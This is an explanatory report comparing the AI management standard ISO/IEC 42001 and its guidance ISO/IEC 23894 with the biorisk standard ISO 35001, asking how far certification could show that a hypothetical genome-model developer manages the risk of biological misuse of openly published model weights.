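# Certifying developers of biological design models: ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management compared with ISO 35001 on biorisk management

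## The three standards and their plan-do-check-act cycle

ISO 35001 and ISO/IEC 42001 are international management system standards for managing risk. ISO 35001 covers laboratories and other organisations that handle hazardous biological materials, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers organisations that develop, provide or use artificial intelligence. Both set requirements for how an organisation manages its policies, objectives and processes, but not for how well any particular product performs. An independent body can check whether an organisation meets these requirements and issue a certificate stating that it does. A companion document, ISO/IEC 23894, gives guidance on managing AI risk but sets no requirements, so organisations cannot be certified against it.

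Some AI models now work on DNA and proteins instead of ordinary text, and people could misuse some of them to cause biological harm. Funders, customers and regulators who worry about this can rarely inspect a developer themselves, so a certificate might help. It would have to show that the developer manages the risk of other people using its model to cause such harm, and that it does so well enough.

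The test case is an invented company, the *example developer*. It employs 30 people, has no laboratory and trains a genome model. It plans to publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, so that anyone can download and run it.

### Biological design models and their misuse

A biological design model is an AI model trained on biological data that predicts or generates sequences, structures or functions of proteins, genes or genomes. The example developer's model learns from DNA roughly as a chatbot's underlying model learns from text. It trains by guessing letters in long DNA sequences and improves by picking up regularities, some of which reflect what the DNA does in a living cell. A researcher can then use the model to estimate whether a mutation is likely to break a gene, or to propose new sequences that resemble working ones.

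People want biological design models for designing medicines, enzymes and vaccines, but the knowledge that helps with those tasks is hard to separate from knowledge that could help someone do harm. Knowing how a virus evades the immune system is useful to a vaccine designer and also to somebody who wants to make a virus more harmful. It is harder to judge how much a given model would really help an attacker, because turning a sequence in a file into an organism or a toxin takes materials, equipment and a good deal of laboratory skill.

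A company that runs its model as an online service can refuse a request, keep a log or close an account. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of those things, and users can train their copies further, including on data that the company deliberately left out. If harm follows, it will probably start in a laboratory that the company has never heard of. The risk therefore involves both a developer with no biological materials and an unknown user who may have some, and each of the two certifiable standards deals mainly with one of them.

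### Requirements and guidance

Requirements standards use "shall", while guidance standards use "should" and "can". Under ISO/IEC 42001, for example, an organisation "shall determine the boundaries and applicability" of its management system, and an auditor can ask to see the document in which it did so. Under ISO/IEC 23894, risk management "should take into account the whole system", but an organisation that ignores this advice has not breached a requirement. The example developer could therefore skip a point about misuse that appears only in guidance and still earn its certificate.

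ISO/IEC 42001 has a second limit because it is a management system standard. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares it with the EU's AI Act and the voluntary AI risk framework from the US standards institute NIST. On Dhiman's reading, ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's processes and leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law. The example developer would therefore have to decide for itself what is too dangerous to publish.

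### How ISO 35001 came about

ISO 35001 developed from CWA 15793, a workshop agreement on laboratory biorisk management that the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) adopted in February 2008 and updated in September 2011. A workshop agreement is less formal than a full standard, and the participants in a CEN workshop agree on it among themselves. *Biorisk* is the risk of accidental or intentional harm from biological material.

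The next step came from arms control, as a disarmament researcher who took part recounts in Arms Control Law's *Increasing assurance under the BTWC through biorisk management standards* (2020). The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans biological weapons, has no system for verifying that its members comply, and in 2009 the researcher urged Belgium to have the European Union press for one. After two years of diplomacy, a much narrower proposal survived. At a Belgian seminar in June 2011, Gary Burns and Toon De Kesel argued for turning CWA 15793 into an ISO standard, which more countries could use in more languages. That October, Belgium formally asked the treaty's members to call for "global and certifiable biorisk management standards". A German delegate objected, and Belgium replied that Germany had already agreed to the proposal as part of the common EU position.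 The final report of the treaty's review conference, in December 2011, had one line on the idea, noting the value of voluntary management standards on biosafety and biosecurity.

This history is relevant to misuse because some of the people who pushed for ISO 35001 wanted it to be a partial safeguard against weapons as well as spills. However, according to Arms Control Law, Belgium's paper acknowledged that governments do not control industrial standards, and that adopting one does not relieve a state of its duty to make and enforce laws.

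The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) then took almost eight years to produce ISO 35001. It deleted an earlier draft, *Laboratory biorisk management system — Requirements*, from its programme in May 2016. The finished standard, *Biorisk management for laboratories and other related organisations* (2019), came out in November 2019, though the arms-control account gives December. ISO's technical committee for clinical laboratory testing prepared it. EVS, the Estonian standards body, says in *Managing biorisk* (2020) that the standard builds on elements of ISO 45001, the standard for health and safety at work. This influence shows in provisions such as a worker health programme.

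ISO amended the standard in February 2024 to address climate action. BSI, the British standards body, told its customers that ISO was adding the same two statements about climate change to a number of its management system standards. ISO/IEC 42001 also contains them. This is slightly odd for the example developer, because its clause 4.1 requires the developer to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue, but no requirement in clauses 4 to 10 mentions biology.

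In January 2026, ISO published ISO/TS 7446, *Implementation guidance for biorisk management for laboratories and other related organizations*, a technical specification that accompanies ISO 35001. The 139-page document adds no requirements to the standard. It explains how laboratories can meet the existing requirements, with guidance on tasks ranging from commissioning a facility to choosing gloves.

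ISO's catalogue has listed ISO 35001 at stage 90.92, "Standard to be revised", since 28 November 2025. ABSA International (2026), an association of biosafety professionals that is supporting the revision, reports that the working group first met on 20 March 2026 and expects a new edition by November 2028 at the latest. The scope registered for the new edition is word for word that of the 2019 edition and covers only hazardous biological materials. The working group may still change that wording, but nothing in the registered project so far indicates that the new edition will cover AI models or data.

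### Where the AI standards come from

The two AI documents come from a different committee, the subcommittee on artificial intelligence that ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The guidance came first, in February 2023. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), numbered ISO/IEC 23894, applies an older general document, ISO 31000:2018, to AI. It keeps the clause structure of ISO 31000 and adds AI-specific advice where the subcommittee thought the general text fell short. For the first three principles of risk management (that it should be integrated, structured and customised), the AI column reads "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018".

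The requirements followed in December 2023 as ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (ISO/IEC, 2023). Dhiman describes it as the first certifiable management system standard for AI and traces its descent from ISO 31000 through ISO/IEC 23894. India adopted the standard in July 2024. CEN approved the text unchanged as a European standard on 13 March 2026 and gave its members until September 2026 to withdraw conflicting national standards. It had already adopted the guidance unchanged in February 2024, as *Information technology* (CEN-CENELEC, 2024).

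The subcommittee's examples suggest which harms it had in mind. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 singles out automated decisions that nobody can explain, systems that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, and systems that keep changing during use. The early part of ISO/IEC 23894 focuses on bias, fairness and the people about whom a system makes decisions. These concerns make sense for a bank that scores loan applicants, but a genome model makes no decisions about people, and the concern is a user with bad intentions. The example developer can still apply either document to misuse, but it will find few relevant examples to follow.

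### The shared clauses

Plan-do-check-act is a repeating cycle of planning, carrying out, reviewing and improving. In the introduction to ISO 35001, ISO spells out the four steps for biorisk:

- Plan: set objectives and establish the programmes and processes needed to deliver results in line with the organisation's biorisk policy.
- Do: carry out those processes as planned.
- Check: monitor and measure activities against the policy and objectives, and report the results.
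- Act: take action to improve performance continually.

The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 has no such description, but Dhiman counts the standard in the same family, alongside ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. The clause structure supports this grouping. ISO/IEC 42001 follows ISO/IEC's harmonized structure, a template of identical clause numbers, clause titles and core text for management system standards. The seven main clauses of ISO 35001 have the same numbers and titles. Clauses 4 to 6 roughly correspond to planning, 7 and 8 to doing, 9 to checking and 10 to acting.

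ISO charges for the full text of ISO 35001. Its free preview includes the contents list, introduction, scope and first definitions, but not the requirements. The comparison below is therefore based on the clause titles and has not been checked against the wording of the clauses.

| Clause | Step | ISO 35001 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Context of the organisation | Plan | Context; interested parties; scope of the system; the biorisk management system | Context; interested parties; scope of the system; the AI management system |
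| 5 Leadership | Plan | Commitment; policy; separate entries for top management, senior management, a biorisk management committee, a biorisk management advisor and scientific management | Commitment; AI policy; roles, responsibilities and authorities |
| 6 Planning | Plan | Hazard and threat identification; risk assessment; risk mitigation; performance evaluation; objectives | Risk criteria; AI risk assessment; AI risk treatment; AI system impact assessment; objectives; planning of changes |
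| 7 Support | Do | Resources and worker health; competence and personnel reliability; awareness and training; communication; documents and information security; non-employees; personal security; suppliers | Resources; competence; awareness; communication; documents |
| 8 Operation | Do | Operational planning; commissioning and decommissioning; maintenance and calibration; physical security; materials inventory; microbiological technique; protective equipment; decontamination and waste; emergencies; transport | Operational planning; AI risk assessment; AI risk treatment; AI system impact assessment |
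| 9 Performance evaluation | Check | Monitoring and measurement; internal audit; management review | Monitoring and measurement; internal audit; management review |
| 10 Improvement | Act | Incident, nonconformity and corrective action; continual improvement | Continual improvement; nonconformity and corrective action |

The top and bottom rows of the table nearly match, so an organisation that needed both certificates could handle much of the paperwork in one system. The middle rows differ more, especially clause 8.

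### One turn of the cycle

If the example developer seeks certification to ISO/IEC 42001, it will find the requirements easy to follow in the identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024).

Planning starts with clause 4. The company identifies the external and internal issues that affect its AI work, considers the intended purpose of its genome model and determines its own role, which here is chiefly that of a developer. It identifies the interested parties and decides which of their requirements the management system will address. Then it defines and documents the scope of that system. If the scope covered data collection and training but left out the release of the weights, the management system would largely miss the risk of misuse.

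Under clause 5, top management adopts an AI policy and makes somebody responsible for conformity with the standard and for reporting on how the management system performs. In a company of 30, this may well be a founder with several other jobs. Under clause 6, the company sets risk criteria, the limits it uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and designs processes for assessing and treating risks. In a document called the statement of applicability, it lists the controls it needs and gives a reason for each inclusion or exclusion. It also designs an AI system impact assessment, a documented process for judging the model's effects on individuals, groups and societies. That assessment has to cover "foreseeable misuse", which is the closest that clauses 4 to 10 come to addressing the example developer's problem.

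The company then carries out its plan. Clause 7 requires it to provide the resources and ensure that people whose work affects its AI performance are competent. Under clause 8, it conducts the risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when it proposes a significant change. It also implements the treatment plan and verifies that the plan works.

Clause 9 covers checking. The company decides what to measure, how and when. It runs internal audits of the system against both the standard and its own rules, and top management reviews the results. Under clause 10, the company corrects any fault and deals with the consequences. It then looks for the cause and for similar faults elsewhere, and changes the management system if necessary.

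That last step begins when there is a *nonconformity*, meaning the organisation has failed to fulfil a requirement. Harm alone does not necessarily count. If a stranger misused the published model and the example developer had followed all its own procedures, clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 would not obviously oblige the company to do anything. The title of the matching clause in ISO 35001 includes "incident" as well as "nonconformity", which suggests a wider trigger, but the text of the clause is available only in the paid standard. ISO/IEC 42001 partly addresses the gap through an optional control that gives outsiders a way to report adverse impacts, and through the management review, which has to take account of changes in the organisation's circumstances. Still, a company that wanted misuse by others to trigger corrective action would be wise to write that rule itself.

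Plan-do-check-act works because a later round can repair the mistakes of an earlier one. A laboratory that finds a weakness in its waste treatment can fix the procedure before the next batch. The example developer, however, cannot fix weights that thousands of people may have already copied. It also has little to monitor, since copies that run on other people's computers send back no logs. The company therefore depends almost entirely on the planning it does before release, and what it learns afterwards can improve only its next model. A staged release, in which the company first offers the model to a few vetted users, would give it something to check while it can still change course, but the standard does not require one.

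### Where ISO/IEC 23894 fits

ISO/IEC 23894 is narrower and more detailed. It is not a standard for a certifiable system. Its clause 6 describes a process in which an organisation establishes the context and criteria, identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats risks, and then monitors and reviews the outcome. Communication with interested parties and record-keeping have their own clauses. Notes in clause 6.1.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 refer readers to ISO/IEC 23894 for advice on how much risk to accept and how to put risk management into practice. The notes do not match the steps of the process to clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, but the match is fairly clear from what the clauses contain.

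| Step in ISO/IEC 23894 | Planning under ISO/IEC 42001 | Operation and review under ISO/IEC 42001 | Nearest clause title in ISO 35001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope, context and criteria | 4.1 to 4.3 for context and scope; 6.1.1 for risk criteria | 9.3, when circumstances change | 4.1 to 4.3 |
| Identification | 6.1.2: find risks that aid or prevent the AI objectives | 8.2 | 6.1.1 Hazard and/or threat identification and analysis |
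| Analysis | 6.1.2: judge consequences, likelihood and level of risk | 8.2 | 6.1.1 and 6.1.2 Risk assessment |
| Evaluation | 6.1.2: compare the result with the criteria and set priorities | 8.2 | 6.1.2 Risk assessment |
| Treatment | 6.1.3: choose options and controls | 8.3 | 6.1.3 Risk mitigation |
| Monitoring and review | 6.1.1: plan how to evaluate the actions | 8.1, 8.3 and 9.1 | 6.1.4 and 9.1 |

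The two middle columns show that ISO/IEC 42001 covers risk in two places. In clause 6 the organisation designs its method for handling risk, and in clause 8 it applies that method repeatedly. An auditor can therefore check whether the example developer has a sound method for assessing misuse and whether it used that method on this particular model before the release date. In ISO 35001 the titles about risk are all in clause 6, and clause 8 covers the daily running of a laboratory.

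ISO/IEC 23894 has no separate step for the AI system impact assessment. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation uses the results of this assessment in its risk assessment to help judge how severe a risk's consequences would be.

None of this formally links the AI guidance to biorisk. ISO 35001 is more than three years older than ISO/IEC 23894 and could not have referred to it. The three documents do share a vocabulary. All of them draw on ISO Guide 73, an ISO glossary of risk terms, and both ISO 35001 and ISO/IEC 42001 define risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad. ISO 35001 adds the narrower term biorisk, which concerns harm from biological material. An AI developer and a biosafety officer can therefore mean much the same thing by likelihood, consequence and treatment, even if they are concerned with quite different dangers.

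### Laboratory practice in the clauses, AI controls in an annex

The two certifiable standards differ most in where they place practical measures. ISO 35001 places them in its clauses, and its contents list shows no annexes. Nine of the ten parts of clause 8 concern laboratory work, such as an inventory of biological materials, physical security, decontamination and transport. Clause 7 adds similar measures for staff, including personnel reliability.

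In ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, clauses 4 to 10 are general. They take up about 12 pages and would suit a hospital, a bank or a games studio about equally well. The practical measures are the 38 controls in Annex A, with about 25 pages of guidance in Annex B. The organisation must compare its own choice of controls with the Annex A list, but it can leave out those it does not need if it gives reasons, and it can add its own.

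The roles that each standard names show the same contrast. Clause 5.3 of ISO 35001 lists a biorisk management committee and a biorisk management advisor separately. The companion guide, ISO/TS 7446, defines the advisor as someone who gives guidance on developing, implementing, maintaining and continually improving the biorisk management system. It also defines scientific management as the person or group in charge of the organisation's scientific programme. So a laboratory that follows ISO 35001 has a specialist to consult and a committee where colleagues can discuss a risky project, both distinct from the people who run the science. The public preview does not include the wording that determines how independent the committee must be or whether it can stop a project.

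ISO/IEC 42001 does not name a comparable specialist. Top management assigns the two general responsibilities for conformity and reporting, and a control in Annex A calls for AI roles "according to the needs of the organization". The guidance on that control suggests areas that may need someone in charge, including safety, security and human oversight, but does not mention biology. The example developer could plausibly pass an audit without employing anyone who has worked with pathogens. The competence clause is its best reason to hire such a person, since a company can hardly assess the misuse of a genome model if nobody there understands what misuse would involve. But the company determines which competence it needs, and an auditor with a software background may not think to challenge its decision.

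Laboratories exercise judgement under ISO 35001 too. ISO describes the standard as a system suited to "the nature and scale of any organization", and the companion guide has an annex on selecting biorisk controls. The clauses fix the subjects a laboratory has to consider, but a clause on protective equipment, for example, does not require everyone to wear the same equipment. Experience with dangerous materials has shaped the list of subjects, which is so specific that it fits only one kind of workplace. The example developer has no materials to inventory, no waste to decontaminate and nothing to transport.

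The general clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 can easily accommodate a genome model, but two developers can hold the same certificate after choosing different controls, and whether biological misuse gets serious attention depends on what each found in its own risk assessment. The standard also lets an organisation design controls beyond those in Annex A. If the example developer is conscientious, it could borrow the committee and the advisor from ISO 35001, enter both in its statement of applicability, and give the committee a say over whether to release the weights.

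## Scope: whether a model developer falls under each standard

The example developer can set up a biorisk committee like the one in ISO 35001 without anyone's approval. Getting certified to that standard is harder, because a standard applies only to the organisations and risks within its scope, and ISO wrote this one for facilities that handle dangerous organisms and toxins. ISO/IEC 42001 has nearly the opposite problem, because almost any AI developer falls within its scope and can then choose which of its activities the certification covers.

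### The definitions in ISO 35001

Under clause 1, ISO 35001 applies to any laboratory or other organisation that "works with, stores, transports, and/or disposes of hazardous biological materials". What counts as material depends on a chain of definitions that ISO gives in clause 3:

- A *biological agent* is a microbiological entity, natural or engineered, that can replicate or transfer genetic material and may cause infection, allergy, poisoning or other harm in people, animals or plants. Bacteria and viruses are examples.
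- *Biological material* is anything that consists of such agents or their harmful products, such as toxins, or that contains or may contain them. A blood sample can qualify.
- *Biorisk* is risk in which biological material is the source of harm.
- *Biosecurity* means practices and controls that reduce the risk of loss, theft, misuse, diversion or intentional unauthorised release of biological material.

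The example developer's products fail at the first step because they are not biological agents. The model's weights are numbers in a file, and a sequence that it proposes is a string of letters. Neither can infect a cell, and copying a file is not biological replication. The products contain no agents, so they are not biological material either. Stealing the weights is therefore not in itself a biosecurity breach as ISO uses the term.

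For a designed sequence, ISO 35001 begins to apply roughly at synthesis, when someone builds what the sequence describes. A note to the standard's first definition extends "engineered" to synthetically derived agents, so a virus that a laboratory assembles from ordered DNA counts as much as one taken from a patient.

### The case for a wider reading

The definition of biorisk does not specify whose material causes the harm, and a note to it lists misuse among the possible causes, alongside accidents and theft. If a stranger used the published genome model to make a virus more harmful and then released the virus, the source of harm would be biological material. The risk therefore looks like a biorisk, even though the developer has never handled a pathogen.

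That argument is sound, but it shows only that the risk fits. The organisation also has to fit clause 1. Three of the clause's four verbs, storing, transporting and disposing, plainly describe physical activities. The fourth, "works with", is looser and could describe a company that models viral genomes. However, the object of all four verbs is hazardous biological material, so whether such a company fits depends again on the definitions. ISO also says that the standard is not intended for testing food and feed for microorganisms or toxins, or for the risks of genetically modified crops in agriculture. Software is not on that list, but ISO did not need to exclude it because the standard's opening sentence on scope does not include it.

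A second argument starts from clause 7.5.4 of ISO 35001, on information security. The clause's wording is available only in the paid standard, but ISO 35001 developed from an older European agreement that is public, CEN's *Laboratory biorisk management* (2011). That agreement requires an organisation to identify sensitive information and control access to it through a review and approval process. An explanatory note warns that the information a laboratory produces may be as valuable or as damaging as the agents and toxins it holds, which is close to the concern about a genome model.

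Biosecurity specialists still treat sequence data as information that may need protection. The *Information Security Program Plan Template* (2025) from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, cites ISO 35001 and gives genomic information from high-consequence pathogens as an example of what a facility may need to protect. It covers such information from creation to disposal and prompts the facility to record who authorises transfers and how staff redact documents for outsiders. A laboratory that trained a model on its own pathogen genomes could sensibly add the model's weights to the information it protects.

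Both documents assume that a laboratory exists, though. CEN defines a laboratory as a room designated for work on biological agents or toxins, and its notes are not requirements. The template from Sandia National Laboratories refers to companion plans for transporting material and accounting for it. Information security is also meant mostly to stop people from obtaining what the owner wants to keep, whereas the example developer wants to give its weights away. A release that management approves is neither a theft nor a leak. A review process could block the release, but the organisation itself decides what is sensitive. In Sandia's template, the scientific manager or director makes that decision.

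The third argument is the weakest. It relies on a note on physical security in ISO 35001, which includes information among the assets that an organisation may have to protect. Physical security there means physical measures against unauthorised access, such as a lock on a server room. A laboratory already within scope can use the note to decide what to secure, but the note does not extend the standard to a company that has a server room and no laboratory.

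CEN's agreement allowed an organisation to exclude requirements that did not suit its nature if it justified doing so, but the organisation could not claim conformity if an exclusion affected its ability or responsibility to control biorisk. Although the example developer could fairly justify excluding waste treatment and transport, it would still be outside the agreement's scope because CEN intended the agreement for organisations that handle agents or toxins. The public part of ISO 35001 contains no similar rule on exclusions.

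Other publications also treat ISO 35001 as a standard for handling material. *The vital importance of a web of prevention for effective biosafety* (Novossiolova, Whitby and colleagues, 2021) places it under the safe handling and transport of agents and toxins. The paper discusses dual-use research, whose results could serve harmful ends as well as good ones, under a different heading. It describes the standard's security role as protecting agents and toxins and preventing unauthorised access. The review *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* discusses the standard as a certification system that includes laboratories at the two highest containment levels, BSL-3 and BSL-4. ISO's companion guide adds no requirements, so it cannot widen the scope, and the revision now under way has so far kept the same scope wording.

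### DNA synthesis as a precedent

Another ISO standard, *Biotechnology — Nucleic acid synthesis — Part 2* (ISO 20688-2, 2024), covers the step of turning a sequence into a molecule. It sets requirements for producers of double-stranded DNA shorter than ten million base pairs (the paired letters of DNA). Its definitions of biosafety and biosecurity come from ISO 35001, but much of the biosecurity work happens while the order is still a text file, before any DNA is made.

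Under clause 4.4 ("Biorisk management and safety control"), a producer should screen each ordered sequence against a list of pathogens and toxins, and have a procedure to ensure that customers who order a *sequence of concern* are legitimate. ISO defines this as a sequence of at least 50 base pairs that encodes biological functions or directly confers or increases toxicity or the ability to cause disease. Read literally, the first half of the definition would cover most ordinary genes, so a producer needs some further list or judgement to apply it. Sellers should also know who receives their products and tell customers when an order contains a sequence of concern.

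Under the standard, a producer "can" establish a biorisk management system, and ISO suggests ISO 35001 as one possible basis. Berman (2026), in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, writes that providers must have biorisk management, which is stronger than ISO's own wording. Clause 4.1 of the standard does require a documented process for assessing biosafety and biosecurity risks. Clause 6.2, which Berman reprints, only recommends screening, but a producer that gets a match "shall" either investigate further or reject the order. If the DNA comes from a regulated pathogen or toxin, the producer must also obtain a written description of the intended use and, whenever possible, verify that it is consistent with the customer's activities. ISO recommends keeping the records for at least eight years.

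The example developer makes no DNA, so ISO 20688-2 does not apply to it. The standard is still a useful precedent, because in it ISO's biotechnology committee made assessing sequences and customers part of biorisk management. A company that ran a genome model as an online service could similarly assess requests and accounts, but not after it had published the model's weights.

The example developer also cannot safely leave the whole task to DNA producers, because Berman warns that AI can now be used to design dangerous sequences that are not on the regulatory lists. Berman also notes that ISO 20688-2 covers only DNA, although many viruses of concern are based on RNA.

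### Three developers

The example developer is the simplest case because it has a model but no biological material. It is harder to classify a company that has both a genome model and a laboratory, or a university group that trains a similar model and releases the weights.

| Developer | ISO 35001 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| The example developer | Outside, because it holds no hazardous biological material | Eligible |
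| Company with a model and a laboratory | Eligible for its laboratory | Eligible as a whole or in part |
| University group that releases weights | Outside, unless the group handles such material itself | Eligible on its own or as part of the university |

The second company can obtain an ISO 35001 certificate that covers its laboratory but not its model. ISO allows a management system to cover only certain functions or sections of an organisation, and "top management" then means the people who direct the part covered. The head of the laboratory could therefore be top management for the certificate, while the chief executive decides, outside the certified system, whether to publish the model's weights.

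*Implementation of a Biorisk Management System in Armenia for ISO 35001:2019 Certification* describes how one laboratory prepared for certification. The project began by comparing the laboratory's practices with clauses 4 to 10 of the standard. Five phases of preparation followed from April 2021 to March 2022, and the certification company Bureau Veritas carried out the final audit in May 2022. During the preparation, the laboratory set up working groups, assigned responsibilities, wrote standard procedures and trained staff, including in how to run an internal audit. The second company could do all this conscientiously without discussing its model. Its certificate would be accurate, but it would give a funder no assurance about the model's weights.

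The laboratory's system would cover a toxin that the model had designed if the laboratory produced it, as it would any other biological material. The company could also use the system to protect unpublished weights as sensitive information. The system would not control what outsiders did with a published copy of the model.

It is unclear whether ISO 35001 covers a company that hires a contract laboratory to test its designs. ISO counts subcontractors as workers if they work under the organisation's control, so a developer that commissioned tests with hazardous agents and directed them closely might "work with" biological material in the sense of clause 1. That would bring at most the tests into scope. Similarly, a university group that works only on computers does not fall under ISO 35001 merely because colleagues elsewhere on campus run a certified laboratory.

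### Why ISO/IEC 42001 admits all three

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation, "regardless of size, type and nature", that provides or uses products or services that use AI systems. An organisation can be a public or private institution or part of one, whether incorporated or not. If it belongs to a larger body, only the part within the scope of the management system counts as the organisation. The university group can therefore seek certification without involving the rest of the university.

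A group that gives away its model weights very likely falls under ISO/IEC 42001, even if it is debatable whether free weights are a product or service. Clause 4.1 requires an organisation to consider the AI systems it develops, provides or uses, and an accompanying note lists AI developers among the possible roles. The model's subject makes no difference, so the developer of a genome model qualifies on the same terms as the developer of a customer-service chatbot. A funder therefore can't learn how a developer handles biology from the fact that it falls within the standard's scope.

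### What a developer can leave out under clause 4.3

Under clause 4.3 of ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation sets the scope of its own AI management system. It has to consider the internal and external issues it has identified and the relevant requirements of interested parties, and then document the scope. The standard's requirements, including those on planning, operation and controls, apply only to activities within that scope. If a developer leaves the release of model weights out of scope, it can conform to the standard without assessing the risks of that release.

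A developer with several models could certify its system for an older one and leave the new genome model for later. This would be difficult for a 30-person company whose main product is the genome model, because little would remain to certify. The example developer is more likely to leave out the release decision. It could define the scope as "design, training and testing of genome models" and treat publication as a separate business decision by the founders. An auditor might find this odd, because clause 4.1 requires the company to consider the intended purpose of its AI systems, and this model is intended for publication. But the company only has to *consider* that purpose when it sets the scope, and clause 4.3 does not require it to include its riskiest activity.

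The clause also does not require a company to explain what it leaves out of the scope. This is strange, because a company that omits a single Annex A control must justify that in its statement of applicability. CEN was stricter on a related point and barred organizations from claiming conformity if their exclusions weakened the control of biorisk. A similar rule for the scope of an AI management system would make it much harder to leave out the release decision.

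The requirement to consider interested parties offers some protection. ISO/IEC 42001 defines them to include anyone a decision can affect, which would cover people at risk from a pathogen made using the model. However, the company decides which parties are relevant and which of their requirements its management system will address, and members of the public are unlikely to send it any requirements.

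A funder is in a stronger position because it could make a grant conditional on a scope that names the genome model and includes the decision to publish its weights. The company would then have to consider this condition under clause 4.3, since the notes to clause 4.1 suggest contractual obligations as a relevant issue. The funder should also ask for the documented scope, because the shorter description on a certificate may not show where the boundary lies.

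## Hazard identification

A funder who gets the genome model and its release into the certified scope ensures only that the developer will look for risks there. The risks it finds depend largely on where the standard directs it to look. ISO 35001 has a laboratory consider dangerous materials and people who might deliberately misuse them. ISO/IEC 42001 has a developer consider anything that could affect its own objectives for AI, and covers misuse in a separate assessment of the system's impact. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the public part of ISO 35001 specifies a biological capability to test for or a test to run.

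### Hazards and threats in ISO 35001

ISO 35001 defines a *hazard* as a "source or situation with a potential for causing harm", and a *biohazard* as a potential source of harm caused by biological materials. It defines a *threat* as a potential cause of an incident. For biosecurity, a note narrows this to people with the "motive, means, and opportunity" to cause harm intentionally. ISO took the general definition of a threat from an older standard, ISO 28002, and added the note for ISO 35001, so the committee evidently wanted laboratories to consider attackers as well as accidents.

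A freezer full of virus samples is a hazard, and a technician who plans to steal some of them is a threat. A laboratory needs to think about both because they require different measures, and better freezer seals, for example, would not stop the technician.

Clause 6.1.1 is titled "Hazard and/or threat identification and analysis", and clause 6.1.2 covers risk assessment. Both begin on the same page, so the requirements are probably short, but their wording is only in the paid text. Without it, the "and/or" in the title leaves open whether a laboratory may identify its hazards and skip the threats. The matching title in ISO/TS 7446, the companion guide, uses "and", but because the document is guidance, it does not settle what the clause requires. The guide also has a seven-page Annex A on identifying and characterising biorisk, which is only in the paid text. Its public definitions include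 the *insider threat*, meaning people who use authorised access to harm the organisation, "wittingly or unwittingly".

The example developer is outside the scope of ISO 35001, but the standard's definition of a threat fits the developer's problem fairly well. Publishing the weights gives nobody a motive, though it may give some people better means and gives everybody the opportunity to use the model. Insider threats matter mainly before release, when an employee could leak an early version that the company had decided to withhold. The term "hazard" fits less well. Published weights could count as a "situation" with a potential for harm, but they are not a biohazard, because that term requires biological material.

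### Risks to the company's own objectives

The 26 definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 do not include "hazard" or "threat", and the four clauses on risk (6.1.1 to 6.1.4) do not use either word. The standard also adopts the vocabulary of ISO/IEC 22989, a separate document of AI concepts and terms, so the two words may still have a defined meaning in an AI management system.

Under clause 6.1.2, the company needs a process that identifies "risks that aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives", which it sets itself. Suppose the example developer's only objectives are to publish the most accurate open genome model of its size and to get researchers to use it. If a stranger used the model to make a pathogen, the company could still achieve both objectives, at least until the misuse became public. If the company also aimed to give no meaningful help to attackers, the same event would be a failure to meet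 that objective. A funder worried about misuse should therefore read the AI objectives before the risk assessment.

Clause 6.1.1 partly limits the company's discretion. It requires the company to determine which risks it needs to address to "prevent or reduce undesired effects", and to take account of the system's domain, application context and intended use. The domain of a genome model is biology, so an auditor could fairly ask why biology is missing from the results. A note to the same clause says that the organisation should first adopt a view of risk suited to its context, and that it can borrow a definition from the sector where the system is used. The note's example is ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety guide that treats risk in terms of harm. The company could equally borrow the definitions of hazard and threat from ISO 35001, but it is not obliged to.

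The process must then assess each risk's consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies and, where applicable, its "realistic likelihood", and determine the level of risk. It must be designed so that repeated assessments can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". For a genome model, this may be the hardest requirement in the clause to meet. Two competent assessors ought to reach similar conclusions about the same model, which is hard when they have no agreed test to run. The problem also arises outside biology. Adams, in *Lessons from businesses on using ISO/IEC 42001*, a BSI blog post, reports that early adopters want to treat AI risks like any other risk but find them more subjective.

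### Foreseeable misuse

Clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to consider misuse. The AI system impact assessment must determine the potential consequences for individuals, groups and societies of a system's deployment, intended use and "foreseeable misuse". The company must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment, even if the misuse would not affect any of the company's objectives. According to a note in the standard, the company must also document all identified risks, including those from misuse, and reflect them in the statement of applicability.

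Much depends on the word "foreseeable", which the standard does not define. A team of software engineers may honestly foresee less than a team that includes a virologist. The clause also requires the company to take into account the technical and societal context in which the system is deployed. This makes sense for a hospital's triage software, but a model that anyone can download has no single context, so the example developer would have to guess at the most worrying ones.

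The two standards also cover different kinds of harm. In ISO 35001, harm covers damage to property and the environment as well as anything that makes people, animals or plants less healthy. The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 covers only effects on individuals, groups and societies. If a genome model could help somebody create a disease of wheat or cattle, a laboratory using ISO 35001's definitions would count the dead plants or animals as harm. The example developer would have to identify the harm through its effects on farmers' income or the food supply. A careful assessor would take this extra step, but assessors with no background in agriculture could easily miss it.

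A note to clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 allows the organisation to require more specialised assessments, such as for safety, privacy or security, and biosecurity could plausibly be another. In 2025, ISO and IEC published guidance on impact assessments as ISO/IEC 42005. The paid text is worth checking for its detailed advice on misuse, though it is only guidance.

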